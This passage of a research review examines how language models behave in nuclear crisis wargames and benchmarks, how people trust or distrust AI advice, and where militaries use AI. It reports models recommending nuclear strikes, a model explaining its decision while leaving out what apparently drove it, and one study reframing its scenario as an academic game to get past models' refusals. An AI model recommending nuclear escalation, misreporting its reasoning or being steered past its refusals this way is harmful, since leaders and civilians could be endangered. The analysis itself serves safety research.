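Jensen and colleagues, at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington and the company Scale AI, used a very different method. Two experts in international relations wrote 151 short scenarios, 76 of them about escalation in a crisis. The rest were about arms control, whether to build nuclear weapons, and how to stop another country from building them. The researchers replaced "Actor A" in each scenario with the name of a real country and sometimes added sentences that raised the pressure. Eight models from American and Chinese companies answered each of the 9,514 resulting versions five times, which produced about 380,000 answers.

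For every escalation scenario, each model recommended one of five actions: not escalating, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force, or using nuclear force. The share of answers recommending a nuclear option ranged from 8 percent for ERNIE, from the Chinese company Baidu, to 23 percent for GLM, another Chinese model. Nearly all of these answers recommended a threat. Recommendations to use nuclear force made up less than 2 percent of each model's answers, and Claude made none.

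Jensen and colleagues think this is consistent with the nuclear taboo, but they worry that tools that suggest nuclear threats so readily could help make such threats normal. Johnson has a similar worry about simulated attacks. The benchmark shows that models give advice that could have this effect, but nobody in the study read the advice, so the study didn't test whether it does.

The models also answered inconsistently. When a model was asked the same escalation question five times, all five answers agreed only 43 percent of the time. For 24 percent of the questions, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. DeepSeek did this for 42 percent of the questions, and Gemini for 13 percent. A leader who disliked the first answer could therefore often get a different one by asking the same question again.

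Consistent answers did not guarantee restraint, however. Gemini was the most consistent model on the escalation questions. It recommended no escalation more often than any other model, in 58 percent of its answers, but it also recommended nuclear use more often than any other, in 1.9 percent.

Changing the country affected the models' choices more than adding pressure did. With North Korea as Actor A, the models chose nuclear options in 31 percent of answers on average, compared with about 10 percent for the United States. When the researchers told the models that the country's survival was at stake and that a strategic nuclear strike was a possible response, the rate rose significantly for only three of the eight models, and by at most 8.3 percentage points.

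Multiple-choice questions leave out most of what a real adviser could suggest. To test how much this mattered, Jensen and colleagues asked a small sample of the questions again with "None of the above" as an extra option. The models chose it in 12 of 64 answers about escalation. Across all subjects, most of the 40 alternatives they proposed combined or qualified the listed options, for example by backing diplomacy with pressure. Only one included a nuclear element, so the missing choices probably didn't cause the low rate of nuclear use.

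### Why 95 percent and 2 percent can both be right

Much of the gap between the two studies comes from how their results are counted. Payne's figure is the share of games in which either side reached the tactical level at least once. An average game lasted about 16 turns and involved about 31 choices. If each choice had an independent 2 percent chance of being a nuclear strike, the chance of at least one strike in a game would be about 47 percent (1 − 0.98³¹). At 10 percent per choice, it would be 96 percent.

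Choices in a real game aren't independent, because a strike by one side makes a strike by the other more likely. Even so, a low rate per answer isn't very reassuring, because a government that relied on a language model throughout a long crisis might consult it hundreds of times. At 2 percent per answer, it would almost certainly receive a recommendation to use nuclear weapons at some point, though a leader would still have to accept it.

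The rest of the gap probably comes from differences in the situations the models faced. Payne's models played to win against an opponent that escalated in return. They played leaders with assigned personalities and could see when they were falling behind on what GPT-5.2 called "the only victory metric". Models answering the benchmark had no opponent, no score and no penalty for recommending restraint. The extra sentences in the benchmark suggest that alarming language alone explains only a little of the difference.

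The assigned personalities explain some of the more colourful behaviour. Payne calls Gemini "the Madman" because it treated unpredictability as a strategy on 29 percent of its turns. Its instructions described Beta's premier as known for unpredictable behaviour that kept adversaries guessing, and Gemini sometimes repeated their wording. But the instructions can't explain all of it, since the other two models also played the premier and treated unpredictability as a strategy much less often. Payne responds similarly to the objection that the Cold War setting determined the results.

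Neither study shows that models are more willing than people to use nuclear weapons, because neither gave people the same task. Survey evidence also makes the comparison less clear than the headlines suggested. In the survey by Smetana and colleagues, 34 percent of American government employees were likely to advise a nuclear strike on Iran even when the public opposed it. That is far above the rate for any model in the benchmark, though the survey's scenario was probably more provocative than many of the benchmark's.

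### Striking an enemy that cannot retaliate

*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) describes a game with no possibility of retaliation. Two fictional nations compete for a resource called oranium, and only one has nuclear weapons. The model advises that nation in the final round, after nine rounds of escalation that are identical in every run. Launching destroys the other side and wins the game at no risk. The instructions say that the leadership expects to win, and they don't mention civilians or morality. Touchent presented the scenario as an academic game because some models, Claude Sonnet in particular, refused to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike.

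In the deterrence model's terms, *r*, the chance of retaliation, is zero, so fear of retaliation can't restrain anyone. Only *T*, the weight of the taboo against striking, still can. The language model should launch if *G*, the gain from striking, is greater than *T*. Touchent varied *G* by placing the nuclear-armed nation badly behind, level or comfortably ahead.

GPT-5.2, Mistral Large 3 and Qwen3-Max launched in every English-language run, even when they were about to win. *T* seems to have been close to zero for them in this game. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 launched in 90 percent of runs when it was losing, but never when it was level or ahead. It behaved as though using the weapons was bad, but less bad than defeat. It is therefore too simple to say that language models have no nuclear taboo, at least for models released after those in Payne's tournament.

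Touchent then gave the same instructions in Japanese. When the two sides were level, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 93 percent of the English runs but only 17 percent of the Japanese ones. When it was already winning, its launch rate fell from 40 percent in English to zero in Japanese. The rate for Google's Gemini Pro 3.1 fell from 53 percent to 13 percent when it was ahead, and stayed at 100 percent in the other two situations. Five of the nine models launched equally or almost equally often in every language.

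A further test on Claude Sonnet varied the language of the instructions and the language of the reasoning separately. When the instructions were in English, Sonnet launched in 93 percent of runs if told to reason in English and 37 percent if told to reason in Japanese. When the instructions were in Japanese and it was told to reason in English, it launched in 80 percent, which is not clearly different from 93. The launch rate therefore seems to depend more on the language of the reasoning than on the language of the instructions.

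When Sonnet reasoned in Japanese, it raised considerations that weren't in the instructions. In one run it declined to launch, reasoning that nothing justified the "moral cost". Moral language was also associated with restraint in English. When Sonnet was ahead, it launched in 1 of the 13 runs that contained moral words and 11 of the 17 that didn't. Touchent cautions that this doesn't show that moral language caused the restraint, since the model produces its reasoning and its decision together.

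One explanation is that restraint comes partly from language. Japanese has words built on *hibaku*, meaning exposure to the atomic bomb, for survivors, buildings, trees, streetcars and even pianos. A model trained on Japanese texts may have learned to associate nuclear weapons with victims more closely in Japanese than in English. If so, a model could acquire some of the taboo against nuclear weapons without feeling fear, which would count against the idea that only creatures that feel fear show restraint.

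The evidence for this explanation is suggestive at best. None of the models' responses mentioned Hiroshima or Nagasaki. French instructions also reduced Sonnet's launches to zero when it was ahead, though France has no comparable history, and its stated objections in French were mostly that the destruction would be excessive. Small changes in the English instructions could have just as large an effect. When Sonnet was ahead, telling it to write out its analysis in English raised its launch rate from 40 percent to 93 percent, a bigger change than the fall from 40 percent to zero with Japanese instructions. A staff officer who added that instruction to get more thorough advice would have no reason to expect it to make a nuclear strike more likely.

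### Forecasting the other side

Real proposals for AI advice, such as Peters's, would mostly use a model to predict what an enemy will do. Payne's tournament also tested this ability, because each player had to forecast its opponent's move before choosing its own. These forecasts may be better evidence of the danger to a real leader than the strikes are, since a forecast can lower a leader's estimate of *r* even if the model recommends nothing.

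The forecasts were fairly good on average. Claude's came within 50 points of the opponent's actual move 66 percent of the time, on a scale where a single step among the nuclear options is usually 50 to 150 points. Claude showed almost no tendency to guess too high or too low. GPT-5.2 tended to expect too much restraint, which would have made a leader relying on it a little too bold, while Gemini tended to expect too little, which would have made a leader a little too fearful.

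The largest errors came at the most important moments. Between 6 and 11 percent of each model's forecasts were at least 200 points too low. On the final turn of the game about a threatened regime, Gemini predicted that fear of its superior arsenal would keep GPT-5.2 from using nuclear weapons and that GPT-5.2 would mobilise conventional forces instead. GPT-5.2 chose tactical nuclear strikes, and the accident rule escalated them to all-out war. In another game, Gemini noted that GPT-5.2's repeated empty threats might be hiding preparations for a real strike, but still predicted only a threat.

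Claude made a similar mistake when it was close to victory with one turn left. GPT-5.2 had failed to carry out an earlier threat, and Claude took this as a sign that its opponent's resolve was weakening. GPT-5.2 then threatened to destroy major cities and won. A long record of restraint is reasonable evidence of how an enemy will act on an ordinary day, but weak evidence of how it will act when it is about to lose everything. An average accuracy score would hide such mistakes because most turns in a crisis are more like the ordinary day.

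The benchmark points to a possible error in the other direction. If a forecasting tool made the same associations as the benchmark's models, it would predict nuclear threats from North Korea about three times as often as from the United States. The difference might reflect real policy. Jensen and colleagues note that Pakistan, which came second to North Korea, threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack, and that China's promise not to use nuclear weapons first often appeared in the models' responses. But the difference might also reflect how English-language texts describe North Korea. Either way, an American president who relied on the tool would become more afraid.

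### Why the models escalate

Critics have offered different explanations for the escalation. *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, War on the Rocks, April 2026) attributes it to the texts on which the models are trained. The classic works on nuclear strategy explore threats and resolve, and much less has been written about how to end a nuclear war or live with a defeat. Governments also publicly overstate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence requires enemies to believe them, and they keep their doubts private. A model trained only on the public record may therefore treat the threats as sincere.

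*Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026), also published in War on the Rocks, in September, suggested that the rules of the games might be responsible for the escalation. League and Dawson work at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons for the United States. They had AI players lead two nuclear-armed countries with an old border dispute. At first the players set their own goals and described their moves in their own words. They carried out some nuclear demonstrations but avoided war, even after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. Then League and Dawson told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons.

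League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, and they are open about how little this proves. Their game differed from Payne's both in leaving goals open and in having no menu of moves, and they don't know which difference mattered. But the results for GPT-5.2, which appears in three of the studies, suggest that the situation does matter a great deal:

| What GPT-5.2 had to do | How often it chose nuclear use |
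|---|---|
| Answer a single escalation question (Jensen and colleagues) | Under 2% of answers |
| Play a game with no deadline (Payne) | 17% of games |
| Play a game with a deadline (Payne) | 100% of games |
| Win a game against an enemy that cannot retaliate, with English instructions (Touchent) | 100% of runs |

The figures count different things, and Payne's probably include some threats. Still, training texts alone can't explain such a range, because the model had presumably learned from the same texts each time. Goals, deadlines and the absence of retaliation seem to account for much of the variation.

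The training texts could still be a cause. Touchent's results suggest that a model can draw on different parts of what it has learned when it reasons in a different language. League and Dawson also report that in their wargames about Napoleon, France always invaded Russia in 1812, whatever the state of the game. A model that reproduces history in this way might also reproduce Cold War strategy.

The models also differed in how far they escalated. In Payne's scenario testing alliances, two copies of GPT-5.2 never went past nuclear signalling, while Claude and Gemini went as far as threatening cities. Training may be part of the reason. Payne suggests that GPT-5.2 was reluctant to escalate because the people who rated its answers during training preferred peaceful ones. Panda and Reddie describe this as a theory about why models escalate, but Payne uses it mainly to explain restraint, and admits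 that nobody outside OpenAI can confirm it.

Panda and Reddie argue more broadly that games between models show how models behave, but very little about how people would fight a nuclear war. This seems right, and it weakens Payne's second reading, in which the models reveal how fragile the human taboo is. It does less to weaken the worry about models advising leaders, since a leader who consults a model needs to know how it behaves. League and Dawson reply that people and AI may make future decisions together, so researchers should study both.

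They propose starting with one fixed version of one model and running a single scenario a few hundred times. Players would either be given a goal or set their own, and would either choose moves from a menu or write them freely. If nuclear use appeared only when the game supplied a goal, the earlier studies would have measured the effects of their own rules more than the models' behavior. The experiment would cost little, but its results might become outdated. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all released newer models since Payne's tournament, and those models might play differently.

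## How people respond to AI advice and to automated nuclear threats

A language model that recommends nuclear strikes can do harm only if people listen to it, so step 4 of the claim depends on how people treat a machine's advice. They may trust it too much (automation bias), a mistake Petrov avoided in 1983. They may also reject it even when it is better than their own judgement (algorithm aversion).

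In a nuclear crisis, a leader who trusts AI too much (automation bias) might believe a false estimate that a disarming strike would work, and one who trusts it too little (algorithm aversion) might ignore a correct warning that the strike would fail. Either mistake could be disastrous. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives an example of algorithm aversion from 1988, when the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. According to the paper, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification under extreme stress.

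### Cadets identifying aircraft

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave an aircraft-recognition task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Military Academy. They compared the cadets' results with those of 702 young, university-educated people from nine countries who had done the same task in 2022. Each person saw ten aircraft and had seven or ten seconds to judge from the wings and tail whether each was friendly or hostile. In most rounds, the person then received a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst and could keep or change their answer. The researchers randomly varied who gave the advice, whether the adviser had been extensively tested or was still being tested, and whether the advice was right.

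Half the rounds were easy enough for people to check the advice against a guide. Across all the easy rounds with AI advice, including those in which the AI was right, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 percent and members of the public in 9.0 percent. When Kahn and colleagues counted only the rounds with wrong advice, and adjusted for age, sex, practice scores and views about AI, they estimated rates of 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for the public.

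Skill may explain part of this gap. In the practice rounds, cadets were right 77 percent of the time and the public 52 percent, hardly better than guessing, and a person who is guessing has good reason to take advice. The gap remained after adjustment for practice scores, so skill is probably not the whole explanation. But the cadets did the task three years after the public, when AI was more familiar, so the study can't show that military training made the difference.

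The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 percent of rounds. This figure probably exaggerates their aversion to AI advice. Kahn and colleagues say they looked only at rounds in which the AI contradicted the person's first answer, but they analysed 516 rounds for the cadets, almost the 524 expected if every easy round with AI advice counted (236 cadets, five rounds each, AI advice in four of nine conditions). Many of the cadets who "rejected" correct advice had probably already given the answer the AI recommended.

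The adviser's testing influenced the cadets most. They changed their answers in 8.5 percent of rounds when the adviser had undergone extensive testing and 4.6 percent when it had not. Whether the adviser was a human or an AI made almost no difference. Testing is a sensible reason to trust aircraft-recognition software. But nobody can test a forecast of nuclear retaliation against real cases, so a president told that a system had passed extensive tests might trust it for the wrong reason.

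Knowing a little about AI may be worse than knowing nothing. In the survey of 9,000 adults that supplied the public sample, people with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among those who knew the most. A head of government who has seen a few impressive demonstrations could easily be in the middle group.

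### Soldiers approving strikes

*Black Box Warfare* (*Journal of Conflict Resolution*, July 2026) reports two experiments that come closer to a decision to kill. According to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), 2,015 Israeli military personnel used a close replica of a real AI targeting tool and decided whether to approve strikes. The researchers found strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage.

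*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky 2026) reports on a study that Yahli Shereshevsky ran with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers, and the study found no automation bias. Shereshevsky thinks legal scholars have been too quick to assume that soldiers will rubber-stamp a machine's suggestions, but he warns that this is a single study with clear limitations.

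The soldiers trusted the tool less than they trusted officers, but that doesn't mean they trusted it too little. For example, if 70 percent of soldiers had approved a mistaken strike on an officer's advice and 60 percent had approved it on the tool's, most people in both groups would have been too trusting.

The gap between officers and the tool disappeared when participants received more detailed information. Such explanations, which designers often recommend as a safeguard, should help people recognise good advice but could also remove a protection against bad advice. In the earlier example, a report that put the chance of retaliation at 0.5 percent changed the leader's choice only if the leader was more than about 97 percent sure the report was right. An explanation that raised the leader's confidence from 95 to 98 percent would permit the strike, even if the report was wrong.

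By contrast, press reports from Gaza describe Israeli operators approving suggestions from an AI system called Lavender in as little as 20 seconds. The European Leadership Network notes that these reports rely on six unnamed intelligence officers and remain largely unverified. Both accounts could be true, because people in an experiment may take more care than people working through a long list of targets. Commanders can also tell operators how far to trust a system, so even a sceptical operator may follow its advice.

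In experiments for the Australian Army Research Centre, participants made decisions about lethal force in realistic simulations. The results suggested that people sometimes give no weight to an AI tool's data.

### An AI warning of a North Korean attack

*AI-nuclear integration*, Tao's summary of an undergraduate thesis on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes the most relevant experiment, which is also one of the smallest. In it, 113 people responded to five imaginary crises between the United States and North Korea. For each crisis, they saw 25 early-warning indicators, such as changes in military communications. They had one minute and 45 seconds to estimate the chance that North Korea would launch a nuclear attack and to decide whether to strike first. After each of the first four crises, they learned whether North Korea had launched.

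In the fifth crisis, the indicators did not look especially alarming. One group saw only those indicators. The other two groups also saw an assessment that put the chance of a North Korean launch at 67 percent and recommended a pre-emptive strike. They were told the assessment came from an AI system, but the experimenter actually controlled it.

| Advice before and during the last crisis | Share who struck first |
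|---|---|
| No AI advice | 8.8% (3 of 34) |
| AI that had been reliable in all four earlier crises | 31.4% (11 of 35) |
| AI that had badly overstated the risk in one earlier crisis | 9.1% (4 of 44) |

The counts in brackets follow from the percentages and the total of 113. Because the groups are small, the reliable AI's true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about 5 to 40 percentage points.

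One visible failure seems to have been enough to make people think for themselves again. This fits a review cited by Kahn and colleagues, which found that people make more automation-bias errors when a system is always highly accurate than when its accuracy varies. If a nuclear warning system had worked perfectly for years, people might therefore fail to question its first mistake.

The AI's advice made participants more afraid by raising *q*, their estimate of the chance that the enemy would strike first. Participants tended to launch once they put that chance above about 61 percent, so anyone who accepted the AI's estimate of 67 percent would probably have launched. This is some evidence that an AI's estimate can push people towards using nuclear weapons. But the experiment tested only a false alarm, so it doesn't show whether a falsely reassuring estimate of retaliation would have the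 same effect.

Tao lists reasons why the effect might be smaller in a real crisis. Leaders would have more at stake and might think harder, and they may be more reluctant than the public to use nuclear weapons. (In the sample, 68 percent of respondents reported no significant relevant expertise.) But stress, time pressure and years of good experience with a system could make leaders rely on it more. A real system might also draw on thousands of indicators, too many for a leader to check.

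Tao's study had no group that received the same warning from a human. Its participants might have followed a general even more readily, so the result is easier to reconcile with *Black Box Warfare*. Refusing also had more serious consequences in Tao's study, where a participant who ignored the warning about North Korea risked a nuclear attack on the United States, than it did for an Israeli participant, who gave up one strike by rejecting a target.

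Tao gave the same crises to two long-outdated language models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, ten times in each condition. Without AI advice, neither model struck first in the last crisis. With advice from the reliable AI, GPT-3.5 struck first nine times and GPT-4 four times, so using one model to check another may not catch an error. In five of the nine GPT-3.5 strikes, the model's explanation cited the early-warning data but not the AI's advice, which had probably changed its decision. A soldier or president who asked for its reasons would have received a plausible but incomplete explanation.

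### Specialists in a simulated crisis

Johnson cites a 2024 Taiwan war game hosted by the Carnegie Endowment as a case in which AI advice slowed decisions. The exercise was closer to a structured discussion. Chivvis and Kavanagh gathered experts on technology and the region to think through a Chinese blockade of Taiwan, and offered them a hypothetical AI assistant that could propose military actions and explain the likely consequences (*How AI Might Affect Decisionmaking in a National Security Crisis*, 2024).

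The experts immediately asked for more information about the system and why it made its recommendations. They wanted to compare its advice with the views of the people in the room before they trusted it. Chivvis and Kavanagh thought the United States could lose the initiative because of the delay from these questions, but that the delay might be worth it if the AI made people question their assumptions. Since the assistant was imaginary and no group worked without it for comparison, the workshop can't show how much a real one would slow a crisis down.

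It also gave reasons to expect the opposite. One expert compared having an AI at the meeting to having Henry Kissinger at the table, because junior analysts might hesitate to contradict it. The agency that owned the best system could also gain influence. If that agency were the Department of Defense, the president might hear the military's assumptions from both the generals and their software.

Participants in a European Leadership Network workshop seemed less inclined to question machine advice. *Towards a better understanding of human bias in nuclear decision-making* (Pogrebna and Paul, 2026) describes how groups of specialists played the same nuclear crisis three times. The first round had no disruptive technology. The second added AI-generated misinformation, deepfakes and cyber disruption, and the third also warned players where bias might affect their decisions. When a decision-support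 tool's output matched a group's expectations, the group tended to treat it as confirmation. "It confirmed what we were already thinking," one participant said. Groups were more likely to sideline output that contradicted them than to explore it, and few identified moments when a user would stop to question the model's assumptions.

This kind of selective trust could produce automation bias and algorithm aversion in the same person. A president who wanted to strike would believe a low estimate of retaliation and find fault with a high one.

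One workshop participant expressed a worry close to that of lost fear, that confident AI predictions, such as a low probability of conflict, could tempt leaders into riskier strategies. But this was an opinion, and Pogrebna and Paul do not report that any group took more risks after seeing a low figure. Every group also played the rounds in the same order, so changes in later rounds could have come from practice.

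### Threats carried out by a machine

AI could also affect leaders who never consult it, if an enemy says that a machine will decide whether to launch. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) tested such a threat on British members of parliament and two samples of the British public. Participants imagined that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030. In two versions, Russia threatened to use at least one nuclear weapon if NATO intervened. Russia's leaders controlled the weapons in one of these, and in the other an automated system would launch if Russian sensors detected a NATO intervention. In a third version, Russia made only an ambiguous threat that did not mention nuclear use.

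Both explicit threats were more believable than the ambiguous one and made people more willing to give in. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) report in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* that members of the public were over 13 percentage points more likely to believe that Russia would launch if the system was automated than if it was not. Automation also made MPs nine points more likely to support backing down, although on average they did not find the automated threat more believable.

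The result for the MPs is the weaker of the two. Just over 100 took part, and if about 50 heard each version, chance alone would produce a gap that large roughly one time in three. Schwartz and Horowitz call the evidence for automation's added effect "somewhat inconsistent". They suggest that MPs may have felt less certain about the risk from an automated system, or disliked being unable to bargain with it, even if their best guess about the chance of an attack was the same.

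A human leader who threatens NATO with nuclear weapons has to fear retaliation, so the threat may be a bluff. An automated threat might be more frightening because a machine carries out its instructions regardless of retaliation, unless someone has programmed it to consider the consequences. Automation therefore raises *r*, the threatened country's estimate of the chance that intervening will bring a nuclear attack.

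An automated nuclear threat can deter even if the target mostly disbelieves it. Suppose a British leader would intervene only if the chance of a nuclear attack were below 1 percent, and puts it at 0.5 percent while people in Moscow control the weapons. Russia then announces that it has automated the launch. The leader is 90 percent sure that this is a bluff, but thinks an attack would be certain if the claim were true. The leader's estimate of the chance of an attack rises to just over 10 percent (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 100), and the leader holds back. Automation changed only about one answer in ten among respondents, so most were less responsive than this imaginary leader.

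AI would have made NATO more cautious here, but that caution would have meant letting Russia keep what it had taken. A government that noticed this effect would have reason to exploit it. Schwartz and Horowitz think the temptation would be strongest for a state that was losing a conventional war or feared that an enemy would kill its leaders before they could respond. Such a state might only pretend to have automated its weapons. Outsiders could hardly verify the claim, because no government would hand over the software for inspection. But a state caught bluffing would find it harder to make its next threat believable, so it might build the system after all.

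Once the system was running, the leader's fear of retaliation could no longer stop a launch unless the leader could still switch the system off. That fear could still influence the earlier decision to activate it. Even a reliable system, once active, would be dangerous in a long crisis. If its sensors had a 1 in 1,000 chance each day of mistaking an exercise for an intervention, the chance of at least one such mistake in 90 days would be about 9 percent. An essay in War on the Rocks argues that such risks outweigh any bargaining advantage a state could expect from AI. A desperate leader might still accept those risks.

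The public samples also saw Russia as more threatening after an automated threat than after an ambiguous one, and became more supportive of military spending and less supportive of nuclear disarmament. Chivvis and Kavanagh describe an experiment by Horowitz and Erik Lin-Greenberg in which people were more willing to retaliate when an enemy's AI-enabled weapon accidentally killed Americans than when a human operator did. If the same is true of nuclear weapons, a country facing an automated system could be more reluctant to start a fight but more determined to retaliate after an accident.

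### From these studies to a head of government

Kahn and colleagues measured automation bias only in rounds where people could check the advice. The task was recognizing aircraft, and a cadet can find the right answer in seconds by looking at a wing. A president who reads that 99 percent of an enemy's launchers are vulnerable has nothing to check that figure against. Habits learned on checkable tasks might still help, for instance by prompting the president to ask how the system was tested, but they would not let the president tell whether the figure was right.

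The participants also knew when advice came from an AI. A president reading a staff assessment might not know that an AI had contributed to it, and would then have no reason to be averse to it as the product of an algorithm. *Black Box Warfare* suggests that a recommendation gains credibility when it comes from a human officer, so an AI's error could become more persuasive as officers pass it up to the president. The staff's scepticism would then matter more than the president's, and the studies of cadets and soldiers are more relevant to the staff than to the president.

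If aversion to AI advice grows with the expected harm to civilians, it might be very strong when the advice is to use nuclear weapons, because far more damage is at stake than in any targeting task. The Israeli experiments can't establish this because they dealt with conventional strikes. Tao's results also show that a frightening warning may override such reluctance.

The study of MPs comes closest to testing the leaders who would make these decisions, but most MPs have never handled a nuclear crisis, and they risk nothing by answering a survey. Backing down over Estonia would be much harder for a prime minister with allies on the phone and troops already under fire.

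### The missing experiment

None of these studies gave experienced officials a nuclear decision and randomly assigned some of them advice that understated the chance of retaliation. *Devil on the Shoulder* (2026), a conference paper, argues that AI advice may push nuclear decision-makers towards aggression, but it relies on theory and on comparisons with reported uses of AI in Gaza and Ukraine.

The experiment would be fairly easy to design. Officials would play a president whose country is losing a conventional war and whose staff propose a disarming strike. They would all receive the same intelligence file, and a careful reader could work out from it that several enemy submarines would survive the strike. One group would get no AI advice, a second would get an accurate AI estimate that retaliation was very likely, and a third would get a false AI estimate that put the chance of retaliation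 at 0.5 percent. A fourth group should get the same false estimate from a general, because Tao's experiment could not separate trust in machines from trust in advisers.

| Groups compared | What a difference in the number of strikes would show |
|---|---|
| False AI estimate and no advice | Whether a misleading tool weakens restraint |
| Accurate AI estimate and no advice | Whether a good tool strengthens it |
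| False estimate from an AI and from a general | Whether people treat a machine's error differently from a human's |

Players should state how likely they think retaliation is, how much damage they expect and how afraid they feel, before and after the advice. If the false estimate lowered their belief in retaliation but did not lead to more strikes, something else, perhaps the nuclear taboo, would be holding them back. If strikes rose while beliefs stayed the same, the tool would have changed how players felt. Players would also need to see the evidence before the advice, so that researchers could tell whether those who already favoured a strike were the ones who believed the false estimate.

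The experiment would need more people than most studies of officials have had. By the usual statistical standards, it would need about 50 players in each of its four groups, or 200 in total, to detect an effect as large as the one Tao found. To detect an effect half as large, it would need about 160 per group, or 640 in total. Lamparth and colleagues recruited 214 national security experts for *Human vs. Machine* (2024), so the smaller version is feasible. The larger one would probably require help from governments.

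No player would expect to die, so researchers could not use the number of strikes in the game to predict how often real presidents would order one. The differences between groups would be more informative, because every group would face the same artificial conditions. Games can also frighten people. According to the European Leadership Network, Proud Prophet, a 1983 American war game that ended in a simulated nuclear exchange, shocked its players and contributed to a shift in American policy away from the idea that governments could control nuclear escalation. Officials might also remember a game in which a disarming strike looked safe, so the researchers would have to tell players given the false estimate that it was false before those players went back to work.

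## Where militaries use these tools and what limits states have accepted

No government is known to let AI prepare the nuclear options its leader would see in a crisis. Armed forces use AI earlier in the process, and its output can be passed on through later stages. In the United States, satellites and radars detect a possible launch, and warning officers judge whether it is an attack. Intelligence analysts estimate what the enemy intends and how many of its weapons a strike would destroy. Planners build options from those estimates, and a few officers and advisers explain them to the president. People at each stage may not know which parts of their material came from software.

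| Stage | American use of AI | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Software tracks possible missiles and people judge the results | Confirmed, though much of it is older automation |
| Warning | Filtering out false tracks, combining data from many sensors | In development or planned |
| Intelligence | Analysing reports and finding targets in Iran | Confirmed, in a conventional war |
| Intelligence | Predicting an enemy's nuclear launch | Alleged |
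| Planning | Planning operations against Iran | Confirmed, in a conventional war |
| Option briefing | Forecasting how an enemy would answer each nuclear option | Proposed |

### From the sensor to the president

Official statements about AI and nuclear weapons are vague. Admiral Richard Correll heads US Strategic Command, which is responsible for American nuclear forces. Defense Daily's *STRATCOM* reports that he told the command's annual symposium that the Pentagon was modernising nuclear command and control and integrating artificial intelligence. Mentioning the two together doesn't establish that AI is going into the command system itself. His predecessor, General Anthony Cotton, said in October 2024 that AI should help people decide but must never decide for them. He also wanted research on the risk that AI would enter nuclear decisions indirectly.

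*Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes missile-warning software that the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing for the US Space Force in 2024. The software uses machine learning to assess whether an object is likely to be a missile from its speed, shape and altitude. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit has since announced plans for a system that would combine satellite, radar and other intelligence and find connections that analysts might miss. Software could also compare a suspected launch with the heat signatures of known missiles, or detect a faulty sensor.

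Tools like these mainly affect *q*, a leader's estimate of the chance that the enemy will strike first. Petrov would have had to guess much less in 1983 if a system had recognised the sunlight on clouds. But Agahi doubts that software good at detecting launches could determine whether a launch was a real threat, because that depends on the political and military situation.

The 2026 war with Iran is the clearest case of AI in intelligence and planning. Paul Scharre and Michael Depp, who study military technology, told War on the Rocks (2026) in June that the Pentagon had used AI to support both. They said nuclear operations were "clearly taking a back seat", and the only nuclear use they mentioned was protecting command networks from cyberattack. According to Agahi, AI greatly shortened the time needed to find targets in Iran. Agahi also cites the 28 February strike on an elementary school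 in Minab as a warning about acting on AI assessments without checking the intelligence behind them. The strike killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. Whatever part AI had in that strike, faster targeting leaves people less time to catch a mistake.

The war may also give leaders too much confidence in these tools. Iran had no nuclear weapons, so a missile launcher that the software failed to find could do only conventional damage. A president considering a disarming strike on a nuclear power might regard the same software as proven, although nobody had tested it on a task where one missed launcher could destroy a city.

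In December 2025 the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, a platform that offers commercial language models, beginning with Google's Gemini, to about three million service members, civilian employees and contractors. The platform is for unclassified work, so it should never handle nuclear war plans. Any effect on nuclear decisions would come from staff officers getting used to asking a model for a first draft.

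The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* makes the strongest claim about nuclear uses of AI. It concludes from government documents, contracting records and commanders' statements that AI is entering "left of launch" work, which means predicting an enemy's launch and finding ways to prevent it. AI Frontiers maintains that armed forces are adopting AI quickly but not for nuclear decisions. Both could be right, since a tool that predicts launches informs a nuclear decision without making it. Pentagon contracts seldom show whose judgement a product has changed. The claim still deserves attention because an estimate that a strike could stop the enemy's launch would weaken fear of retaliation.

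Conventional and nuclear tools may also become less separate. The Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* reports that the Pentagon plans to integrate the command systems for its nuclear and conventional forces, and warns that software meant for conventional operations could then cause a nuclear accident. A misleading estimate from conventional software could presumably reach nuclear systems in the same way.

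### Russia and China

In December 2011 the commander of Russia's missile forces, General Sergei Karakaev, told a newspaper that Perimeter still existed and was on duty. No public evidence shows whether Russia has added AI to the system, or whether it runs all the time or only when someone activates it in a crisis. Its reputation matters either way. In July 2025 Dmitry Medvedev, a former Russian president, reminded Donald Trump of the "Dead Hand", Perimeter's nickname, during a quarrel on social media. Trump responded by ordering two nuclear submarines to move closer. In the experiment by Schwartz and Horowitz, automated threats made people somewhat more willing to back down. Medvedev's threat did not have that effect on Trump, though it was made in an online quarrel.

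SIPRI notes that Russia is also developing Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone that will reportedly operate autonomously once deployed. Neither system is much evidence of what the Russian president reads before deciding, because Poseidon carries out an order and Perimeter is for a time when the president may be dead.

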